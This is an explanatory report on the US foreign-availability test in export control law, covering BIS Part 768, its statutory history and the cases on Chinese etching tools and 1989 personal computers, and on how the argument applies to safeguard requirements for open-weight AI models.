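# Foreign availability in export control and safeguard rules for open-weight AI models

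## Export controls, open-weight models and safeguards

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a listed item, software or technology abroad, or giving it to a foreign national, without a government licence. US law lets officials lift such a control because of foreign availability. Under *Part 768* of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, foreign availability exists when the Secretary of Commerce determines that a country can get an item of comparable quality from non-US sources, in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective.

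A similar argument has entered the debate over AI models that anyone can download. Many researchers want developers to build safety measures into such models before releasing them, and some want governments to require it. Critics answer that foreign developers publish comparable models without the measures, so a domestic requirement would burden domestic firms without stopping anyone. Export control officials have faced a similar argument for decades, sometimes accepting it and sometimes keeping the control anyway.

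### What it means to release a model's weights

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist largely of very long lists of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights until its outputs are close to what its developer wants. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights define a model's behaviour by setting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training is the expensive step, and anyone with a copy of the weights and adequate hardware can run the model without paying for training again.

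The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers send requests over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the developer usually withholds the training data and code, so users can run and change the model but not rebuild it from scratch.

Publishing weights has benefits. Outside researchers can inspect the model and check the developer's claims about it. Users with sensitive data can run the model on their own premises, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of a release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework jointly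 with Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models.

The release of model weights differs from most product launches because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and anyone can study, modify and share them. A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. Flaws are also harder to fix in open models, because a corrected set of weights helps only those who choose to download it, whereas a company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once. Legal terms offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues mention Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

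This would matter little if open-weight models were far weaker than closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models lagged by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the gap at "only several months".

### Safeguards that have to travel with the weights

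A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Some safeguards are applied outside the model. The developer checks who its customers are, filters inputs and outputs, watches for patterns of abuse and closes accounts. Others shape what the model learns. The developer trains it to refuse certain requests, or removes hazardous material from its training data.

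Publishing a model's weights removes the safeguards around the model, because they all depend on the developer controlling users' access to it. Tse and colleagues examine this stage by stage and conclude that protection has to shift to measures that take effect before release. The safeguards inside the model are released with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them through further training, known as fine-tuning. Most people fine-tune for ordinary reasons, such as adapting the model to a new task, but even that can accidentally weaken its safety training. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards can work at it on a private machine, unmonitored and with no time limit.

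A safeguard on released weights is about as useful as it is tamper-resistant, meaning hard to remove for someone who has the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that technical safeguards on open models will resist only some amount of intervention, and it leaves open how effective the different kinds will be.

How much resistance a model's safeguards need depends on the most capable person who might try to remove them, rather than the average user. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of actor, from ordinary users who never touch the weights to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. They worry that one skilled team could remove a model's safeguards once and republish it, so that ordinary users need only download the result.

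Filtering the training data currently looks like one of the more robust safeguards. In the studies that Tse and colleagues review, models trained on filtered data withstood hostile fine-tuning far better than models whose developers added protections afterwards, and they performed as well on unrelated tasks. However, a model can still use a dangerous fact missing from its training data if someone supplies it, for example through a connected search tool.

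### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civil and military uses. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the EAR apply to nearly everything located in the United States, to US-origin items wherever they are, and to some foreign-made goods with enough controlled US content. Items include software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. Most of the time this has no practical effect, because an item can fall under the EAR without needing a licence.

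Whether an item needs an export license depends on what it is and where it is going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, which its *Part 738* divides into ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. Each entry has a code. In 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and the remaining digits show, among other things, why the United States controls the item. The regulation lists fourteen reasons, including national security, missile technology, regional stability, crime control and anti-terrorism. The reason matters because the foreign availability procedure covers only national security controls. Codes whose second and third digits are 99 mark unilateral controls, which other governments have not necessarily matched.

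The exporter then checks a chart with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X where the two meet means that the shipment needs a licence. BIS gives the example of a hypothetical item worth $10,000, controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, that is being shipped to Chad. The chart has an X for Chad under the relevant national security column and none under anti-terrorism. Because one X is enough, the exporter must either apply for a licence or find an exception that fits. The exception for low-value shipments does not apply because its limit for this item is $5,000.

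If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is usually called a "deemed export". Letting the person inspect the material or discussing it with them can be enough. According to BIS's guidance page *Deemed Exports*, licences typically go to universities, high-technology research institutions, biochemical firms and the medical and computer sectors, while US permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses are exempt. The most conspicuous use of the idea that a foreigner's access counts as an export came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from two of the US developer's models (Fortune, 2026).

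Software and technology fall outside the EAR if they are published, meaning available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting them on a public website is one recognised way to publish. BIS makes two exceptions, for some encryption software and for machine-ready files that produce firearms or their frames and receivers. Weights that a developer posts for anyone to download and share appear to count as published. Export controls on AI have therefore concentrated on other things. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces them from tighter controls on advanced chips bound for China, beginning in October 2022, to a classification written in January 2025 for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

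An export control therefore restricts who may receive an item without changing it, whereas a safeguard requirement changes the item but lets anyone have it. Anyone applying an argument from one field to the other has to account for this difference.

### Three premises and a conclusion

US export control law already includes the idea that a rule fails when people can get the same thing elsewhere. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, enacted in 2018, states that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective in keeping those items from buyers, and that multilateral controls are the most effective.

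In AI policy, the closest concept to foreign availability is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues argue that a new open-weight model adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply. They also caution that small increases across many releases can accumulate.

Others have made this argument against restricting open weights in general. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that closing access, on its own, moves the security problem into spaces that are harder to see and govern. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a report by NTIA, the US agency that advises the President on telecommunications, says that a country that prohibits open weights while others allow them must somehow keep its citizens away from foreign websites.

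Those arguments concern whether developers may release weights at all, while the version discussed here concerns safeguards on the models they do release.

1. A government requires a particular safeguard in the open-weight models that its own developers release.
2. Foreign developers release comparable models without that safeguard.
3. People who intend misuse switch to the foreign models.
4. So the requirement costs something and prevents nothing.

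The first premise describes a kind of rule that was still mostly a proposal when Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025. They found no enforceable US framework specifically for open-weight models, and in the European Union they found a code of practice that developers could join voluntarily. The section on US export controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026 compares this premise with what the US government has ordered. A requirement could also include a clause that relaxes it once another developer releases a comparable model without the safeguard. The section on rules that depend on what other developers release covers such clauses.

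Premise 2 is a factual claim about supply, and it depends mostly on what counts as "comparable". Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release openly. But foreign developers do not all behave alike. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 in stages, following the framework it helped write. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The think tank RAND advised NTIA to ask which foreign actors could re-create equally capable models, which concerns future as well as present supply. Export control law has a worked-out method for assessing such claims, with four criteria and rules of evidence. The sections on the four-part test and on how officials have proved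 and decided foreign availability explain the method, and the section on applying the four criteria to open-weight models applies it to premise 2. The section on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common control lists, covers the related assumption that foreign supply will stay the same whatever governments agree among themselves.

Direct evidence on premise 3 is scarce because it concerns people who would rather not be observed. The premise holds only if these people know of the foreign model, can run it and find it good enough for their purpose. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. The closest historical comparison is encryption in the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong American products while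 foreign ones were on sale. The section on that episode examines whether buyers switched to the foreign products.

The last line is a conclusion, though critics often state it as fact, and it contains two claims. The first is that the safeguard imposes a burden, which may differ greatly between, say, filtering training data and delaying a release. The second is that the safeguard prevents nothing, which is a much stronger claim than that it prevents less than its supporters hope. The section on controls that stay although foreign supply exists examines the inference from "others sell it" to "the rule is pointless" in export control, where Presidents have had the power to reject it. The section on what a safeguard requirement prevents when an equivalent model lacks the safeguard examines the same inference for AI.

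## The four-part foreign availability test in US law

The argument against safeguard requirements uses a fact about foreign supply to reach a judgment about the rule. A US official who wants to end an export control because of foreign supply has to establish both the fact and the judgment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the procedure in Part 768 of the EAR, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. Most of the text dates from 1996, and it still divides the world along Cold War lines into "controlled countries" and all others. The controlled list includes Russia, North Korea and China, but also Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania, which all joined NATO in 2004. Officials apply a slightly different test to controlled countries. Part 768 covers only national security controls and leaves out some encryption items, for reasons explained in later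 sections.

### Who can ask, and for what

BIS conducts two kinds of assessment. A denied licence assessment concerns a single export. A company can request one if BIS announces that it intends to deny the company a licence on national security grounds, or within 90 days after such a denial. The company argues that the denial is pointless because the buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere, and its evidence must concern that export. If it succeeds, it gets a licence for the items, countries and quantities on its application.

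A decontrol assessment concerns removing an item's licence requirement, so a successful request helps every exporter of the item. Anyone can request an assessment at any time, and the Secretary can start one without a request. A technical advisory committee can also request one. These committees include industry representatives and officials from the Commerce, Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, and they advise on controls for particular kinds of goods. A committee can certify foreign availability only for items within its expertise, and only to controlled countries.

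The deadline for the Secretary's decision, which Part 768 calls a determination, depends on who started the assessment.

| Who starts it | What they can obtain | Time for the Secretary's determination |
|---|---|---|
| A company that BIS has denied a licence | That licence | 4 months |
| Any other claimant | Decontrol | 4 months |
| A technical advisory committee | Decontrol, for controlled countries | 90 days |
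| The Secretary of Commerce | Decontrol | No deadline |

Exports to non-controlled countries also have a quicker procedure with a weaker test. If BIS lists an item for expedited licensing, a licence application for it counts as approved unless BIS denies it within a fixed time. The foreign item only has to be of "similar" quality, meaning substantially alike, and the country must be able to get it without effective restrictions. The Secretary has 30 days to decide whether an item qualifies. The list of eligible items is currently empty.

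### The four criteria

BIS can recommend a positive finding only if the evidence satisfies all four criteria. The item must be available-in-fact, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality.

An item is available-in-fact to a country if someone produces it there or if the country can obtain it from a third country. Availability therefore depends on the destination, and a machine sold openly in Brazil may still be unavailable to North Korea.

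For non-controlled countries, BIS ordinarily does not treat an item as available if the country could get it only under a national security licence, or something comparable, from a government that coordinates its export controls with the United States. Suppose a French company makes a laser equivalent to a controlled American one, and France requires a licence for it under those coordinated controls. A foreign buyer then faces the same kind of check from either supplier, so the French laser does not undermine the American control. The word "ordinarily" leaves BIS some discretion, presumably for cases in which the other government's licence is a formality.

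For controlled countries, Congress was more sceptical of allied controls. As amended, *The Export Administration Act of 1979* (1979), the law on which BIS based Part 768, counted an item as available if some country produced it and either did not restrict its export to controlled countries or restricted it ineffectively. Listing the item as controlled was not enough to prove that a government's restrictions worked, so an ally with poor enforcement could be a source of foreign availability. BIS blurs this distinction in its online guidance for exporters, where it applies the qualification to items under licence from any member of a multilateral control regime, whatever the destination.

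A non-US source is defined as a person located outside US jurisdiction. BIS also asks claimants how far the foreign item relies on US technology and what US-controlled parts it contains. A foreign product with enough controlled US parts may itself fall under the EAR, which makes it weaker evidence that the control has failed than a product with an independent supply chain.

Sufficient quantity is whatever amount would defeat the purpose of the control, or of denying a particular licence, rather than a fixed number or market share. For a controlled country, BIS defines it as the amount that meets the country's military needs, so that US exports would not significantly add to its military potential. If a country's armed forces need fifty units of an instrument and foreign makers can supply fifty, the quantity is sufficient, even if civilian buyers would take thousands. A foreign company that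 has built only two prototypes would not meet this criterion, regardless of their quality.

To be of comparable quality, a foreign item must have the characteristics that the Commerce Control List gives for the US item, so it must be something that the United States would itself control. The two items must also be alike in what they do, the technology behind them, the performance levels they reach, how long they last and how easy they are to maintain, as well as in any other respect that bears on why the United States controls the item.

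That last clause is probably the most important part of the definition, because it ties comparability to the reason for the control. If the United States controls a pressure sensor because it keeps working inside a missile, a foreign sensor that is equally accurate but fails under heavy vibration would not be comparable, even if most commercial customers never noticed the difference. The clause also lets officials reject a claim over an attribute the definition does not list, as long as they can connect it to the purpose of the control.

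Section 5(f) of the Act, as passed in 1979, required the foreign item to be of "sufficient" quality to make the licence requirement ineffective. The word was later changed to "comparable". A cruder foreign product might be good enough for a hostile army without being much like the American one. Such a product could count towards ending the control under the first wording but is likely to fail under the second. The amended Act let the Secretary consider practical matters such as cost, reliability, spare parts, and the quality of a machine's output, which can count for or against a claim.

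### What counts as evidence

Supplement No. 1 to Part 768 lists 39 examples of evidence that BIS has found useful, grouped by criterion. BIS warns that it generally needs several types of evidence to find that a criterion is met.

To show that an item is available-in-fact, a claimant might produce advertisements in the country's media, sales receipts, shipping documents or photographs of deliveries. The claimant could also submit a letter from a named company official confirming that the company legally can and would sell the item, or an eyewitness report of the item working in the country, preferably with its make and model. A copy of the source country's export control law helps if it shows that the government does not control the item. BIS's examples of evidence for a non-US source include a parts list showing where each component comes from and a patent lawsuit that a US producer lost.

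The examples of evidence for sufficient quantity include a foreign maker's serial production of the item, its inventories and its spare factory capacity. The most extensive example is an authoritative analysis of the world market, with production rates, plant capacities, orders and sales over five or six years. Evidence that foreign countries are not trying to buy the item in the West can also support a claim, apparently because it suggests that they already have enough.

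To show comparable quality, a claimant can submit a sample of the foreign item, operating manuals for both products, or a comparison by an independent laboratory, a trade publication or a Western purchaser. Evidence that the two items are interchangeable also helps. If a claimant relies on a third party's oral statement and cannot get it in writing, BIS asks for a memorandum of the conversation.

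Most of these examples suit a manufactured product with a maker, a price and a factory, although Part 768 defines an item to include software and technology. BIS says the list is illustrative and accepts other credible evidence. It also asks claimants to estimate the economic impact of the control, which is not one of the four criteria.

### From submission to decision

The claimant first sends BIS a foreign availability submission, which should address every criterion. BIS then decides whether the evidence is enough to support a belief that foreign availability may exist. If it is not, BIS seeks more evidence, including from the claimant. According to its guidance, BIS returns submissions whose evidence does not support the claim and explains why. The four-month period starts only when BIS accepts that it has enough evidence to begin, so a claimant with weak evidence can wait considerably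 longer than four months.

BIS then announces the assessment in the Federal Register and notifies the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence community and any other agency that may have information about the item. Those agencies must give BIS the information they have. BIS also gathers evidence from industry worldwide, foreign governments, classified databases and international trade fairs, and seeks an analysis of the military needs of the countries concerned. Other agencies can see source material and draft assessments as BIS receives or produces them.

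After its assessment, BIS recommends a finding for or against foreign availability, and the Secretary decides. The Secretary must consider the views of the Defense and State Departments, but Part 768 gives neither department a veto at this stage. Congress had specified in the amended 1979 Act that the finding did not need any other official's approval.

Within five months of the start of the assessment, the Secretary must write to the claimant and submit a public notice of the result. If the finding is negative, the claimant can appeal. If it is positive, the Secretary usually announces in the notice that BIS has removed the licence requirement or approved the licence. Otherwise, the Secretary announces that the President has overridden the finding on national security grounds, or that the government needs up to four more months to consult its partners about a jointly controlled item.

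The outdated consultation rules refer to the "former COCOM regime", the Coordinating Committee through which the United States and its allies agreed on controls during the Cold War. BIS's guidance refers to negotiations in the Wassenaar Arrangement. While the partners deliberate, the United States may lift its own licence requirement for non-controlled countries.

A foreign availability finding can change when supply changes. If BIS learns that a foreign supplier has stopped selling an item, it can recommend restoring the control. A claim that failed for lack of supply may also succeed once a supplier appears. The Secretary makes a new determination in each case, and BIS publishes it.

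### How far a positive finding reaches

The denied licence procedure could indirectly lead to decontrol. Suppose a control is meant to keep a country from acquiring a hundred machines, and the only foreign maker can supply ten. Denying one American company a licence to sell ten machines achieves little, since the country can buy ten from the foreign maker. But if ten American companies each won a licence with that argument, together they would supply all hundred machines, which the foreign maker could not.

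Under Part 768, BIS does not intend a series of licences granted on foreign availability grounds to remove a control step by step. The Secretary will not approve such a licence if the approval would itself make the control ineffective. After a finding of foreign availability in a denied licence case, the Secretary must consider whether to open a decontrol assessment. Anyone who wants the control removed must then show that foreign suppliers can make it ineffective as a whole, without American sales.

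Under section 768.10, when a decontrol assessment leads the Secretary to lift national security controls on an item because of foreign availability, the Secretary also lifts them on similar items that are no more capable. For example, if a country can buy a machine tool abroad that is accurate to one micrometre, there is little reason to stop it from buying a similar American tool accurate only to five micrometres.

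The rule compares every attribute on which the control is based, so being less capable in one respect is not enough to release an item. A less accurate machine that handles much larger parts would stay under control if part size were one of the reasons for controlling it. Foreign supply of the five-micrometre tool also does not release the more accurate one-micrometre tool from control.

Among non-controlled countries, the Secretary removes the licence requirement only for those to which the item is available. An American company might therefore sell a product to one non-controlled country without a licence but still need one to sell it to another.

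### The 1979 Act and its amendments

Part 768 cites sections 5(f) and 5(h) of the Export Administration Act of 1979 as its authority. Section 5(f) required the Secretary to review foreign supply continuously. If the Secretary found foreign availability, he could not require a licence while it lasted, unless the President decided that ending the control would harm national security. Section 5(h) created a similar procedure for certifications by technical advisory committees.

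A more general provision, section 4(c), applied to the President. As Congress first wrote it, the President was not to control goods that were available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and comparable quality, unless there was adequate evidence that doing without the control would be harmful. In the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* (1985), the U.S. Congress added the condition that the foreign supply made the control ineffective, so a large foreign market was no longer enough to trigger section 4(c) if the US control still achieved something. Congress also replaced "significant" quantities with "sufficient" ones and told the President to put strong emphasis on negotiating an end to foreign supply.

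The rules of proof moved in the opposite direction, towards exporters. In 1979 Congress required reliable evidence for a decision to lift a control or grant a licence, such as a physical examination, an expert opinion or intelligence, and did not accept an applicant's uncorroborated claims. At that time, section 5(f) set no deadline for a finding. Under the final version of the Act, the Secretary had to accept a licence applicant's written claims if reasonable evidence supported them, unless reliable evidence contradicted them. Part 768 still defines reasonable evidence as relevant and credible, and reliable evidence as relevant, credible and dependable. Under the Act, the government therefore needed stronger evidence to rebut a claim than the applicant needed to support it.

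Congress also set deadlines for the Secretary, who had four months from receiving an applicant's claim to reach a finding and one more month to submit the result for publication. If the Secretary missed the second deadline, the government could no longer require a licence for the goods in question. An allied review could extend the process to at most nine months from receipt.

The law behind these protections was often not in force. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) records that Congress renewed the Act for short periods and that the last extension expired in August 2001. When it lapsed, presidents kept export controls going by declaring a national emergency and using their emergency economic powers.

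### Whether decontrol is still mandatory

Congress replaced the 1979 Act with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which repealed nearly all of it, including sections 4 and 5. Part 768 stayed in effect because transition provisions in the U.S. Code preserve rules made under the old Act until someone modifies or revokes them.

The new law has its own, much shorter foreign availability clause. Under section 4813 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary must establish a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in sufficient quantities to make the control, or the denial of a licence, ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", which Congress did not define. Decontrol would clearly qualify, and negotiating with the supplier's government or easing the terms of a licence arguably would too. The clause sets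 no deadlines and does not ban requiring a licence after a positive finding. It is broader than Part 768 in that it covers every item controlled under the Act, whatever the reason for the control.

BIS's regulation still requires decontrol after a positive finding, but the statute no longer does. Under Part 768, the Secretary "will decontrol" the item unless the President intervenes, and this binds the government while the rule is in force. BIS could now make decontrol discretionary by amending the rule, provided it kept some process for assessing foreign availability and some mechanism for addressing it. Before 2018, such a change would have contradicted an Act of Congress. BIS's guidance already uses looser language, under which a positive finding can lead to the "removal or modification" of a licence requirement.

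Exporters have lost other protections too. Part 768 repeats the four- and five-month deadlines, but it counts them from the start of the assessment instead of from receipt of the claim, and it sets no penalty for missing them. It also omits the rule that officials must accept a supported claim unless reliable evidence contradicts it. BIS instead weighs all the evidence and decides whether there is enough. Exporters must still meet roughly the same four criteria as before 2018, but they have less leverage if BIS is slow or unconvinced.

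In the 2018 Act's general statement of policy, Congress observed that unilateral controls on widely available items are less effective and recommended that the government limit such controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. The same section of the U.S. Code requires officials to evaluate continually how controls affect US leadership in science and technology. An exporter can cite these principles, but neither sets a point at which a control has to end.

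Congress took a similar approach to emerging and foundational technologies, meaning those that officials consider essential to national security but that the main control lists do not yet cover. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code requires the officials who identify them to consider how the technologies are developing abroad, how controls would affect their development in the United States, and how well controls would limit their spread. Officials therefore weigh foreign supply, among other factors, before imposing a control as well as afterwards.

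The Secretary of State must then propose that the relevant multilateral regimes control the technology too. If a regime has not done so within three years, the head of the responsible US agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the unilateral control. The law does not require the control to end, even if other countries have declined to adopt it and their companies are selling the technology freely.

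The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still accepts submissions under Part 768, and in February 2026 it sought approval to keep collecting them (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It cited the 2018 clause as its legal authority, although Part 768 itself still cites the repealed sections of the 1979 Act. BIS argued that continuing to restrict items that buyers can get from uncontrollable sources reduces US competitiveness and undermines national security. It estimated that two claimants a year would each spend 255 hours preparing a submission.

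## How foreign availability has been proved and decided

The criteria in Part 768 leave officials a lot to judge, such as how many foreign machines are enough and how similar two products must be. Two well-documented cases show how they have made these judgments. In 2015 BIS decided that China could make its own chip-etching equipment, and in 1989 the Commerce Department decided that the Soviet bloc could get personal computers without American help.

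### Chinese etching equipment, 2014 to 2015

Chip manufacturers build up thin layers of material on a silicon wafer and cut circuit patterns into them. Plasma dry etching makes these cuts with an electrically charged gas. An anisotropic process cuts mostly straight down, which keeps the walls of very narrow features vertical.

In 2014 US companies needed a licence to sell advanced versions of this equipment, listed as 3B001.c on the Commerce Control List, to China. According to BIS's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the control covered tools designed or optimised to make features of 65 nanometres or less, with results that varied by no more than 10% across the wafer. Manufacturers use such tools to make ordinary microprocessors and chips for mobile networks, but also chips for radar and satellite communications.

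On 16 July 2014, SEMI, an association of companies that supply chip manufacturers, filed a submission claiming that Chinese companies made enough comparable tools to make the US control ineffective. BIS found the evidence sufficient to open a formal assessment on 8 September and gave the public 15 days to comment. It asked for the model names of Chinese tools, the companies that made and exported them, production and sales figures, and test results for any Chinese tools that had reached the United States.

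BIS officials also consulted other agencies and exporters, then visited two companies in China. One made tools within the control's parameters, and the other was a foundry (a factory that makes chips to order) that was using a Chinese etching tool. The foundry visit mattered because a toolmaker can show only that its machine meets a specification, not that it is good enough for production. The visits also gave BIS evidence that did not come from SEMI, whose members stood to gain from decontrol.

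BIS announced its decision in the Federal Register (2015) that February, about five months after the assessment formally began, roughly the limit set by Part 768. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security determined that comparable equipment was available to China from a Chinese source in sufficient quantity. The notice names neither of the Chinese companies and includes no production figures, so outsiders cannot tell how BIS decided that the quantity was sufficient. Because China is a controlled country, that decision should have involved comparing Chinese output with Chinese military needs.

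The United States had adopted the control to carry out a commitment in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so BIS did not immediately delete it. BIS sent the State Department a proposal that Wassenaar remove the entry from its common list. In May 2015 it also made the tools eligible for a licence exception called Civil End Users (CIV), as its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) records. The exception let exporters ship certain items to most civilian buyers in countries of national security concern, for civilian purposes, without applying to BIS. The change also covered software and technology for developing and producing the tools. SEMI's members could now use the exception to sell to ordinary Chinese chipmakers, but not to the Chinese military.

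### Etching tools back under control

License Exception CIV depended on exporters being able to tell civilian buyers from military ones. BIS concluded in *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020) that this had become too difficult because countries of concern were deliberately merging civilian and military technology development. It also cited enforcement cases in which supposedly civilian buyers had diverted US goods to military uses. BIS abolished the exception for every item on the control list from 29 June 2020, so exporters who had relied on it needed a licence. BIS did not examine whether foreign suppliers sold the same goods.

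BIS introduced much broader controls on chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022 and revised them a year later. The revision put new etching tools into the vacant paragraph 3B001.c, which BIS (2023) said had been decontrolled in 2015 because of supply from outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The new paragraph covers more precise equipment than the old one, including some machines that remove material roughly one atomic layer at a time. It also covers tools that etch sideways very selectively, which manufacturers need for the latest transistor designs. BIS said that only Wassenaar members could supply the atomically precise equipment. It also reused the next paragraph, 3B001.d, which had once covered tools for depositing material on wafers and which BIS had emptied because of technological progress and foreign availability.

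BIS therefore left the 2015 finding in place. It accepted that China had 65-nanometre etching tools and imposed a new control on equipment that China could not yet make or buy outside Wassenaar. But BIS also restricted exports according to their use. A chipmaking tool that US companies can normally sell to China without a licence, such as an older etching tool, now needs one again if the exporter knows that it will go to a Chinese facility producing advanced chips.

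A government that reimposes a hardware control may be unable to recover machines already sold, but the control can still have some effect because factories need new machines to expand or modernise. The government has no comparable way to stop people using model weights they have already downloaded.

A Chinese toolmaker's success had justified relaxing a control in 2015, but by December 2024 BIS was treating the growth of Chinese supply as a reason for tighter controls. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), it cited China's funding of domestic toolmakers when it extended its controls, including to some foreign-made equipment produced with US technology. An accompanying rule restricted sales to particular companies to impair their ability to make chipmaking equipment.

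### Personal computers, 1989

The earlier dispute concerned desktop computers compatible with IBM's PC AT, which used Intel's 80286 processor. The United States and 16 allies restricted sales of these computers to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, their Cold War export control committee. On 18 July 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced a finding of foreign availability for the computers. Exporters would no longer need licences to sell them to non-Communist countries, and the United States would ask its allies to allow sales to the Soviet bloc.

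*Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports* (Goodwin, 1989) reported that Commerce Secretary Mosbacher counted 70 vendors in 11 countries outside CoCom. The Soviet bloc had obtained machines made in Taiwan, India, Brazil and China, and companies were already assembling AT-compatible computers in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The assembly plants were particularly strong evidence of foreign availability, because suppliers inside the bloc needed no outside government's permission to sell there. A Commerce official quoted in *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) thought it silly to oppose American sales to Eastern Europe in those circumstances.

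The Defense Department had argued against decontrol throughout an 18-month review. A formal policy change would have needed its approval, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that Commerce could proceed without it by issuing a finding that the computers were already widely available. The day after the announcement, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney publicly objected that the sales would give the Soviet bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess". He would have preferred to release only less sophisticated models.

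Cheney's objection makes more sense as a point about scale, since it is hard to reconcile with the finding if the only issue is whether a Soviet buyer could get such a computer. Former and current Pentagon officials worried that large networks of these machines could improve Soviet research, military logistics and communications. Connecting an army's supply depots takes far more computers than equipping a few offices, so the sale of clones did not prove that there were enough of them. The 70 vendors were Commerce's best evidence that there were. One former official also feared that the Soviets would use the computers to design better ones, which might be a risk even if they bought only a few.

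President George H. W. Bush backed Mosbacher, and the order took effect on 15 August, covering more than Mosbacher had announced. Commerce had left out laptops at the Pentagon's insistence, but as Lachica (1989) reported in *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold*, it restored them after a review by CoCom, where some European governments wanted to go further. The order also added a more capable IBM desktop, the PS/2 Model 50.

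Exporters still could not send military versions of the computers to the Soviet bloc or China. They had to ship the newly freed computers to the bloc as complete systems, so that buyers could not put the components to other uses. Strict controls also continued on certain graphics workstations, even those no more powerful than the released desktops. The order kept existing foreign policy limits on sales to countries such as Libya, Cuba and Vietnam.

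Mosbacher also argued that decontrol would strengthen the export control system by removing rules that many scientists and businesspeople considered futile. This argument is separate from foreign availability, although the two often appear together. It depends on officials and companies taking the remaining rules more seriously when there are fewer pointless ones.

US officials used the same procedure for faster computers a few years later. Tech Monitor reported that the director of Commerce's Office of Foreign Availability had announced that systems rated below 67 million theoretical operations per second would no longer require licences, raising the threshold from 12.5 million. The change did not apply automatically to sales to the Communist or formerly Communist countries under CoCom restrictions. If the allies could not agree within four months, US law required the government to act alone.

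### The record of the procedure

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, examined the programme in its early years. In *Export Controls* (1988), GAO found that Commerce had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and had completed nine of them.

| Result of the nine completed assessments | Number | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Decontrol because of foreign availability | 2 | Automatic wafer saws, one kind of infrared laser detector |
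| Clarification that the item did not need a licence | 3 | Floppy disks, two kinds of spectrometer |
| No foreign availability, control kept | 4 | Mask alignment systems, hard disk drives of the Winchester type, aerial film, digital office switching systems |

Commerce found foreign availability for several more items over the following months, including jig grinders, which are precision machine tools, and wire bonders, which connect chips to their packaging. Still, two decontrols were few for a programme that Congress had hoped would shorten the control list. GAO had already testified in *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987) that the 1985 amendments had not reduced the number of controlled products. Companies told GAO that they would not use the procedure much unless it produced results. Ten of the 35 assessments came from industry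 submissions, and seven of those had begun only after March 1987.

The procedure was also slow. Congress had set a 90-day deadline for claims from technical advisory committees, and Commerce had adopted the same target for industry submissions. But the nine completed cases took 16 months on average, and one unfinished case had been open for almost four years.

Much of this time went on gathering evidence. Analysts needed information that foreign manufacturers considered proprietary, and there were few analysts. In May 1987 the office had 19 staff, although 26 were authorised. Before that summer, Commerce generally told other agencies about an assessment only once it had a draft. Intelligence officials told GAO that they could have helped earlier, because their analysts knew far more about a subject than the written reports contained.

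Commerce was also reluctant to publish a finding when the Defense Department disagreed, even though it believed it had the authority to do so. Commerce denied any reluctance and said that considering Defense's arguments fully best served national security. But its officials told GAO that Defense often disputed findings that foreign availability existed and had never opposed a negative one. Disagreements were therefore most likely to hold up the claims on which Commerce agreed with exporters.

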